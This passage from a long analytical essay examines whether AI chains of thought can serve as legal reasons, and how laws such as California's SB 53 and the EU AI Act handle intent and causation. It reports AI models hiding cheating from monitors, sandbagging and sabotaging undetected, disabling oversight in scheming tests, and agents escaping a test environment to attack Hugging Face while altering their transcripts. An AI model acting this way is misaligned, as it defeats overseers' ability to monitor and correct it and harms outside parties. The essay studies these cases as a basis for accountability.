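| Tags attached to the question listed it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
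| The automatic grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

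The professor's row shows how much that standard matters. A keyword such as "professor" appeared in 97.3% of the texts, but Claude Sonnet 4 found that the reasoning depended on the professor's view in only 53.9%. Similarly, a judge can mention counsel's argument without relying on it. An expert witness for the lender could quote the higher figure, and the applicant's expert could quote the lower one.

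The 35.5% in the first row is probably too low, because some answers change between runs for reasons other than the hint. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers shifted in nearly 6,000 runs. If as many shifted by chance under the "earlier conversation" hint, an accurate text wouldn't attribute those changes to the hint. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate to about 50%, which is still poor for anyone who wants to use the text as a statement of reasons.

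Someone refused a loan may never see the model's chain of thought. Using keywords alone, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, which leaves little reason to explain the choice. Either way, a company that passes on only the final answer would leave out most of what the chain of thought disclosed.

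### Changing the law a model cites

Unlike the machine learning systems of 2020, language models can cite legal grounds for a decision on request. *Cited but Not Consulted*, an audit published by Sadhu, Arora and Seth in October 2026, tested whether the cited grounds affect the decision.

They kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal authority. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model must decide in one prompt whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and in another whether it violates Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article it cites should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

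Sadhu and colleagues ran seven open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, with about thirty cases for each comparison, and told them to name the authority they relied on. Depending on the model and material, they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of their texts. The verdict changed much less often:

| Material | What the researchers swapped | Cases in which the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights and U.S. Supreme Court cases | Treaty article or area of law | 30.0% to 76.7% |
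| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| Excerpts from US judgments | Name of a precedent, replaced with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

Neither the largest model nor one built for legal reasoning closed the gap. Some of the changes that did occur may also have had little to do with the law, since rewording the question alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts on one set of human rights cases.

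The low figures are harder to interpret than the paper's title suggests. Changing only a precedent's name may make no difference because the excerpt already describes what the case was about, and a lawyer can apply a case without remembering its name. Swapping an article changes the question, but the correct answer to both questions can be no, so an unchanged verdict may be right. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the correct answers differed. For the confidentiality agreements, that left twelve cases per model, and the verdict changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of them.

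Even that range could come from ordinary mistakes. A model that applied each clause but got 30% of its answers wrong at random would change its verdict in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of such cases. The models' accuracy on these contracts was between 57.7% and 76.7%, so the audit can't distinguish well between a model that ignores the clause and one that applies it badly. The difference would matter to an appeal court, because a judge who misreads a statute has still given her real reason.

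The narrower conclusion is sound. Models named the right authority almost automatically, so its appearance in the text is weak evidence that it affected the verdict. A false note planted among the facts could also lead the same models to the result it dictated.

### An explanation or an alarm

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought isn't an explanation unless someone has verified it. They want each step to matter to the answer, the answer to depend on the steps, the text to disclose every important cause, and the reasoning to be sound. The soundness requirement seems out of place, because a text that accurately reports bad reasoning is a faithful explanation of a bad decision. In Yeung and Weller's terms, soundness belongs to justification. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by saying that soundness isn't strictly required.

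They worry that other researchers skip the verification. An AI classifier sorted 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the chain of thought were unfaithful. But a person who checked 100 papers rejected ten of these classifications, so the true share may be closer to 12%. In law and finance, where they checked the labels by hand, the share was 3 of 13 papers.

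People rationalise too, and courts still accept their reasons. Barez and colleagues answer that investigators can check a person's account against documents, as the judges did in the census case, while users often take a chain of thought at face value. They add that developers can look inside a model, while nobody is allowed to do that to a witness. These are good arguments for checking a chain of thought, but they don't show that an unchecked human explanation is any more reliable than an unchecked chain of thought.

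Korbak and colleagues propose that a second system, a *monitor*, read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, so that a person can review the action or block it. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. A monitor can use such a phrase even if the rest of the text is incomplete, whereas a refused applicant needs an accurate account of her own case. The absence of suspicious text proves much less, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may not need to write down the harmful part of its reasoning.

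This use has good support. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measure monitors' performance directly, which is more useful here than another faithfulness score.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) argues that a good result on one property doesn't establish the other. In its first study, models looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw changed 15 of one model's 59 verdicts, while suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written reasoning was related to the computation. Yet a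 panel of three AI judges, which saw the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, graded only 42% of that model's analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by labelling every analysis "correct".

Their second study used false appeals to authority, much like Young's professor. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into changed and unchanged answers, but a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well. Seven attempts to find where in the model the appeal took effect all failed. Li and colleagues would let a university use such a monitor to flag answers that a false authority had swayed, but not show students the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. A lender could apply the same distinction, using the text to pick out refusals for review without sending it to applicants as the reason.

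Monitoring also depends on how developers build and train the models, and it has recently become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. Overall, though, it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

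*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, training specifically for monitorability improved it across several settings, and improved faithfulness as well. But the paper leaves open whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. It also notes that frontier models are getting better at working without a chain of thought, which leaves a monitor no written steps to read.

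### Attribution inside the model

Some researchers study the model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. They divide this activity into *internal features*, patterns that ideally each correspond to one recognisable concept. These differ from the features of a credit model, which are inputs such as income or missed payments. The researchers then estimate how much each pattern contributed to later patterns and to the output, and can test the estimate by suppressing a pattern. The result is again an attribution, but it covers the steps between input and output.

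Examining a model's internal computation can show that its chain of thought misdescribes how it reached an answer. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others at Anthropic, who gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended at 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. In another case, a model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

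Developers use these methods mainly to audit models before release. According to a summary by the company Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic used them to examine Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks where the model could exploit the grader. In about 24% of training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the task as graded, which the chain of thought almost never mentioned. One of Anthropic's safety reports also has a section on ruling out hidden, encoded content in the model's reasoning.

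None of this gives an applicant reasons for a refusal. Barez and colleagues note that the most detailed methods take a lot of resources and are hard to apply to large models, and that even experts can struggle to interpret the results. A court-appointed expert might use a model's internal features to test a lender's account, but only with access to the model's weights.

### Whether a lender could send it to an applicant

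Suppose a lender uses a frontier model to assess applications and sends each refused applicant the chain of thought. That text is closer to legal reasons than anything the methods of 2016 to 2020 produced, because it can state a rule, apply it to the facts and answer an objection. When a task is too long for the model to do without writing, the text also helps produce the answer. But assessing a loan application probably isn't such a task, since a scorecard does it with one line of arithmetic and a frontier model could decide most applications without writing anything down. The law most often demands reasons for routine decisions like these, where the model least needs the text to reach its answer.

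In 2023, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concluded that machine explanations serve only one purpose of giving reasons, which is to preserve authority. A model's written reasoning can serve others too. Models do better when they write out their steps first, so requiring reasons can now improve their decisions, as it is supposed to improve people's. An applicant can also dispute a sentence more easily than a percentage. But if the loan officer's remark caused the refusal and the text cites missed payments, her appeal will address the wrong point. She may even give up, because the text can be as convincing and as wrong as some saliency maps were.

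The lender's interest in the outcome is the biggest problem. With the early methods, a lender could choose a convenient baseline. With written reasoning, it can choose between the raw text, a summary and a polished letter. Because token selection is usually partly random, the lender could also run the same application through the model ten times and keep the most presentable refusal.

A newer problem is that requiring developers to disclose a model's chain of thought can make it less reliable. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show chains of thought to users, because legal and reputational risks would push companies to train models to write reasoning that looks safe. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat. Anthropic stated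 in its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought. A rule that made the chain of thought evidence against its developer would give companies a reason to abandon that practice. SHAP didn't have this problem, because asking for a SHAP value doesn't change how the model works.

A court could rely less on the text and more on experiments. It could have the lender rerun the application several times with and without the officer's remark and compare the refusal rates. This is the but-for test again, and it works whatever the chain of thought contains. The lender would need to have kept the file, the instructions and the exact version of the model, but a lender that rents the model from a developer may not control the version.

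## 2025 to 2026: intent and causation in frontier AI laws, incident reports and lawsuits

Unlike credit law, which deals with one refused applicant at a time, California's and the EU's laws on frontier models deal with possible disasters caused by software that can work for hours without anyone approving each step. Their drafters relied less on explanations and more on older legal terms for intent and causation, such as "foreseeable", "materially contribute" and "deceptive". In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, so lawyers can now apply these terms to real events.

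### What California's law covers

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

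- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A material contribution is a looser test than but-for cause. SB 53 doesn't specify how large the contribution must be, and the U.S. Supreme Court objected to such a test in *Burrage* partly because it leaves this unspecified. The vagueness is easier to defend in SB 53 than in a criminal case like *Burrage*, where the defendant faced at least twenty years in prison. Under SB 53, a developer that identifies a catastrophic risk has to plan for it and publish a summary, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The version of New York's RAISE Act awaiting the governor's signature in late 2025 was stricter.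 According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in the harm.

Under SB 53, each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests its models against them. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company therefore has considerable influence over which risks it treats as foreseeable, at least until something goes wrong.

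The comparison with a human criminal is harder to apply. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *Law-Following AI* when they warn of agents performing actions "that would be illegal if performed by humans". Murder and theft are defined partly by the offender's state of mind, so someone who takes another person's money by mistake hasn't stolen it. To decide whether a model's conduct would have been theft, a regulator has to imagine a human doing the same thing and then decide what that human was thinking. SB 53 gives no instructions for this. The category of cyberattacks avoids the problem because it doesn't involve a comparison with a human crime.

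Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the definitions in this way to meet opposition. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, but excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. So a near miss is reportable only if the model deceived its developer, and the words "to subvert" suggest that it must have done so for a purpose. A model that misleads its monitors with an inaccurate summary of its work might therefore not qualify.

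SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The concept of good faith doesn't have to be translated for machine learning here, because people make the statements and a court can look at what they knew.

### "Purposefully manipulative" in the EU

One of the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, quoted by Inside Privacy, covers AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The words "or the effect" remove most of the intent requirement suggested by "purposefully", which looks like the highest grade of *mens rea*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces those words to the negotiations. The European Commission had proposed a ban limited to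 systems intended to change behaviour, and the final text added systems that merely have that effect.

The Commission's guidelines go further. A company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. A chatbot that misleads people by making things up isn't covered if its provider warned them that this could happen. On this reading, "purposefully" describes a kind of technique, such as exploiting people's cognitive biases, not anyone's aims. A company's liability then depends largely on its precautions, which is close to a negligence test.

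The causation requirement is more demanding than California's. The technique must lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made (a but-for test), and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

The European Commission's guidelines explain that the AI Act, including its ban, generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, though this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Frontier developers have had their worst incidents at that stage. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, includes the development and internal use of models.

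The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their other duties under the Act. Signatories must report incidents based on causation alone. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code, gives the example of a model that "causes or is reasonably suspected to have caused" serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The law firm BCLP lists reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Suspicion seems the right threshold for a first report, since nobody can establish the cause before investigating.

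### Measuring what a model adds

Developers estimate a model's contribution to a danger with *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with the model and without it. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a difficult task using only the internet, and 15 of another 100 complete it with the model. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with the model, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, which here is 5 percentage points.

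This is a but-for test for a population. It doesn't establish whether one particular person who succeeded needed the model. If the model never hinders anyone, the share of successes that depended on it is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = 5/15, or about 33%

A claimant who had to show that the model more likely than not made the difference would lose. But if the model also misled 3 people who would have succeeded on their own, it must have enabled 8 others to succeed, and 8/15 is 53%, so the claimant would win. Both explanations fit the same results, because nobody can observe the same novice's first attempt both with and without the model. Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness had the same difficulty.

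The result also depends on the baseline. A developer could give the comparison group last year's models and report a small uplift, or give them only textbooks and report a large one. SB 53 partly settles this by excluding information that the public can already get, in much the same form, without using a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore argue that the information was available in a library, but not that a rival's chatbot would have provided it. If five companies' models would each give an attacker the same help, none of them is a but-for cause of the attack, and without this wording each company could excuse itself by pointing to the other four. However, the exclusion covers only information. A model can also correct someone's mistakes, which a library can't do, and SB 53 sets no baseline for that kind of help.

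Other terms have their own measurements, and most fit the legal concept less well than uplift does.

| Words in the law | What a developer can measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Materially contribute" | How much more often people succeed with the model | Whether one attacker needed it |
| "Foreseeable" | Whether the model reaches a capability threshold set in advance | What a reasonable developer would have expected |
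| Conduct that would be a crime | How often an agent breaks rules in simulated work | What the agent had registered on one occasion |
| "Deceptive techniques" | How often a model misleads testers or monitors | Whether it did so to escape control |
| "Purposefully manipulative" | How far conversations with the model change people's choices, compared with a control group | Whether anyone intended the change |

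### Apes, models and scheming

The EU code tells developers to consider what a model tends to attempt (its *propensities*) as well as what it can do (its capabilities). Propensity is the closest these rules come to a measure of intent. Researchers usually estimate it by giving a model opportunities to misbehave and counting how often it does. They call it *scheming* when a model covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers didn't want.

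In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubted that such experiments justified strong claims either way. They compared scheming research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe enchanted researchers by learning 132 signs and by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose most famous "sentence" was sixteen signs repeatedly demanding an orange. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing.

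Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who study scheming in AI models risk the same mistakes. These researchers are excited by the hypothesis and have reputations at stake, they rely on striking anecdotes without control conditions, and they haven't specified what would count as evidence against scheming. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and told it that nothing else mattered. When the model then learned that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The model may have been pursuing a goal of its own or following an emphatic instruction. A court would probably look first at whoever wrote the prompt, as the court in *Coscia* looked at the trader who had ordered the spoofing software.

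In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that an AI agent's behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the inner states that the same behaviour would indicate in a human. Judges infer intent from conduct because they know from experience roughly how people who behave in a certain way tend to think, but they have no such experience with models.

A regulator arguably doesn't need to infer intent. If a model disables its monitoring in 3% of tests, the developer has a problem whether or not the model wanted anything. Summerfield and colleagues might agree, since they take the risk of scheming seriously and give reasons to expect it, such as training that rewards the wrong behaviour. Their demand for control conditions also applies to measurements of how likely a model is to behave this way.

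But even a well-measured propensity differs from intent, because it is a rate over many runs and intent concerns one act on one occasion. Criminal courts generally don't let prosecutors prove what a defendant did by showing that he is the sort of person who does such things. Propensity is therefore a poor translation of *mens rea*, though it is useful for deciding whether to release a model.

### Agents without intentions

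Some lawyers would rather not look for intent in the model. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape liability by having software do what they would be liable for doing themselves. Where a rule requires intention, they propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care.

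Ayres and Balkin argue that the law looks into people's minds mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof of recklessness because speakers who feared prosecution might censor themselves. Current programs, they argue, have no liberty to protect and don't hold back out of fear. Suppose a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a senator. A newspaper that published the list would be liable only if it knew the list was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Ayres and Balkin would instead judge the model's developer by whether it took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing and warning users.

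Even if software can't be deterred, its developer can be, and might block every answer about politicians' crimes, including true ones. Ayres and Balkin respond that the law doesn't excuse a malicious defamer just because people want to read what he wrote. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the malice rule also protects readers' access to true stories that a nervous publisher would drop. Their approach is stronger for agents that take actions, such as moving money, where fewer people have an interest in keeping the standard low.

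*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that machines can't have intentions because they lack minds. Gervais and Nay prefer to treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court held a man to a signed agreement to sell his farm, although he insisted he had been joking, because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. Gervais and Nay would treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or company behind the system. The two proposals are closer than this criticism implies, since Ayres and Balkin also ascribe intentions to programs and both proposals hold a human or a company responsible.

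Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, looks for intentions that people actually had. People choose what a model optimises, what data it learns from, where it is deployed and what to ask it. He would trace these choices and grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was. This gives investigators a useful list of people to question. But intending a model to predict text, or score well on a test, is very different from intending it to break into a company, so responsibility for a break-in would depend mostly on whether it was foreseeable.

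A few researchers still want to put a number on the machine. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and taking the average:

score = (*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) / 5

A system that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, averages 3.2. That puts it at the second-highest of five levels of intentionality, though it anticipates no consequences. Knowledge and recklessness both depend on anticipating consequences, so the average hides the information a criminal court would most want. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the score as unvalidated and intend it as a guide to how much supervision a system needs, which is a more defensible use than judging criminal intent.

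### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many agents had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible, and looked for another way to pass. The attack seemed "primarily motivated" by finding out how the scoring worked, not by stealing the answers.

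METR inferred these motives mainly from messages and about 1,300 transcripts, but the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, which may not reflect what produced their actions. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI systems they described as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. Still, this was better evidence than most scheming experiments provide. The investigators could compare what hundreds of agents wrote with what they did and in what order, much as the judges did in the census case. OpenAI also hadn't designed the test to see whether the agents would attack an outside company, which partly addresses Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about leading prompts. However, there was no control condition, and inferring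 motives from text still requires interpretation.

If the agents had been people, a prosecutor could have proved intent fairly easily, because the agents chose the break-in as a means to their goal and the law ordinarily treats a chosen means as intended. METR also found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

It is less clear whether the event fits California's category of deception. The agents altered records to get a passing score. That may not count if "to subvert" requires a purpose of defeating OpenAI's monitoring, but it probably does if the effect is enough, because false records weaken monitoring whatever the reason for them. The exception for evaluations wouldn't obviously help OpenAI, since this evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not deception. Someone would also have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially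 increased risk of catastrophe. METR's inquiry into motives took more than 15 days, so a duty to report within 15 days shouldn't depend on one.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and hardly needed to know what the agents wanted. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and concentrates on the company. It invokes California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, and makes these allegations among others:

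- OpenAI knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and deliberately removed safeguards while testing them.
- The attack was "entirely foreseeable", given the decision to test such models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- In the weeks beforehand, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the test environment.
- OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models under strict control.
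- OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These are familiar questions about people, and a court can answer them from emails, test logs and testimony. The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two grades of fault, since ignoring a warning is reckless and missing one is at most negligent. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, which helps rebut the claim that it knew but also supports the claim that it was careless.

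The complaint's introduction doesn't give dates for the 80 losses of control. Only those before July would show that OpenAI could have expected another. The state blames OpenAI for withholding details of these incidents.

The complaint also cites as evidence OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the company had written about for nearly a decade. This is fair, but it could discourage candour. SB 53 requires large developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, and every assessment records something the company foresaw. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full version for five years, and a court might later obtain it. A company has less reason to write vaguely if silence also counts against it, which is the result the complaint seeks.

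### Recklessness without concealment

Anthropic investigated similar incidents involving its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

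Anthropic's word "reckless" is also a legal term, but the two uses only partly match. A model that detected signs of a real company's network and continued anyway would come close to the conscious disregard of risk that the Model Penal Code requires for recklessness. A model that considered the signs and wrongly concluded that they were part of the simulation made a mistake that would be negligence at worst in a person. The word "discounted" could describe either case. Researchers might be able to distinguish them, for example by rerunning the test with stronger and weaker evidence that the network is real and checking whether the model holds back. That would measure how the model responds to risk, but it would not settle whether the model is conscious of anything.

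The misconfiguration may matter more legally. If someone hands an employee live explosives and says they are props, that person is the obvious defendant, even if the employee should have looked more closely.

Under SB 53, a model that openly breaks into a real company without hurting anyone apparently causes no reportable incident, while a model that misleads its developer might cause one. Legislators had reasons to single out deception, because a deceptive model undermines the monitoring that other safeguards depend on. But a break-in compromises the company's systems just as much whether or not the model is deceptive, so the EU code's approach, which starts from what the model caused, seems better suited to incident reports.

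### Who has to prove the cause in Europe

California wants penalties and safer practices. Someone who wants compensation also has to connect a fault or defect to the injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes this easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She does have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but Article 10 tells courts to presume some of this:

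- **A defect**, if the company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- **The causal link**, if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Either or both**, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

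The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Like the EU's liability experts in 2019 and Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2026, the directive's drafters changed who has to prove causation without redefining it in computable terms.

In the earlier chest pain example, the man's family could argue that software that gives a confident score from an incomplete record is defective. If the company defied a court order to hand over its test results, the court would presume that the software was defective. The presumption for scientific complexity could also cover the medical question, which the experts' proposals on technological difficulty might not have covered. But the family would still have to show that the causal link was likely, and the company could answer that prompt treatment saves only 40% of such patients.

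The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, and only individuals can claim compensation. Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't use it, and neither could a borrower whose only harm was being refused a loan. A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. Companies will probably try this defence often for models that even experts can't fully interpret.

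A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI system's output, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would not have had to show what a properly tested model would have done, a comparison nobody can run, but would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

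### Whom people blame

In the United States, juries often decide who caused a harm and how to divide the fault. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the system's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. In a second experiment, when the user had specifically asked for the hacking, the ratings were 82 for the user and 62 for the system.

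The participants' ratings seem to follow who chose the harmful act, not just the but-for test. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, they thought the loss was about equally unlikely without the user and without the system, but still rated the user as more of a cause. Lawyers add roughly the same consideration to but-for cause when they look for a legal cause, but it creates a difficulty when a machine makes the choice, because nobody can sue a machine.

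Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people divide fault when they can't assign any to the AI system. They trained 199 Americans in simplified tests of carelessness, but-for cause and foreseeability, and gave each of them two of four cases, such as an AI system that leaked a manuscript or deleted a company's data. The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system. They then learned that the system isn't a legal person, and divided the fault again without it.

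About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks blamed the system in at least one case. Three of them initially divided the blame in the manuscript case the same way, with 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. They then reassigned the system's 15% differently. The table applies their answers to a loss of $100,000, assuming that the user has no money.

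| | Victim | Company | User | Victim receives if each pays only its own share | Victim receives if the company is liable for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first juror gave the system's whole share to the company. The second kept the other parties' shares in the same proportion to one another. The third moved blame onto the victim and the user and reduced the company's share.

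Nguyen and colleagues call it leakage when the system's blame ends up with the victim or the user. Leakage occurred in 71 of 97 answers that blamed the system (73%) when measured against the first juror's approach, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when measured against the second's. The lower figure is safer to quote because the higher one depends on the assumption that the company should take all of the system's blame. In two of the four cases, the researchers wrote the story so that the company contributed nothing to the harm, so a juror who gave it none of the system's blame may have been right. Real jurors also deliberate, hear lawyers argue, and may never think of the software as a separate party.

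The experiment then tested whether knowing the financial consequences changes jurors' findings. Some states make a defendant liable for the entire award if its share of the fault reaches 51%. After learning of such a rule, one participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, and explained this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, which the case hadn't mentioned. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just below the level at which the victim would have received nothing, and gave the same reasons as before. Such changes were rare, occurring in 10 of 258 answers from people who had learned of a rule with a threshold and 3 of 131 from people who hadn't. But nobody who explained one mentioned the money, so human fact-finders too can give reasons that leave out what probably influenced them.

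Because jurors seldom distorted their findings, Nguyen and colleagues recommend making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim can collect the full award from whichever of them can pay. The EU's directive already imposes joint liability on companies liable for the same damage. Joint liability protects a victim when blame shifts from the system to a user who cannot pay, but it did not help the victims in 23 of the 97 answers, where the system's blame had shifted only to them.
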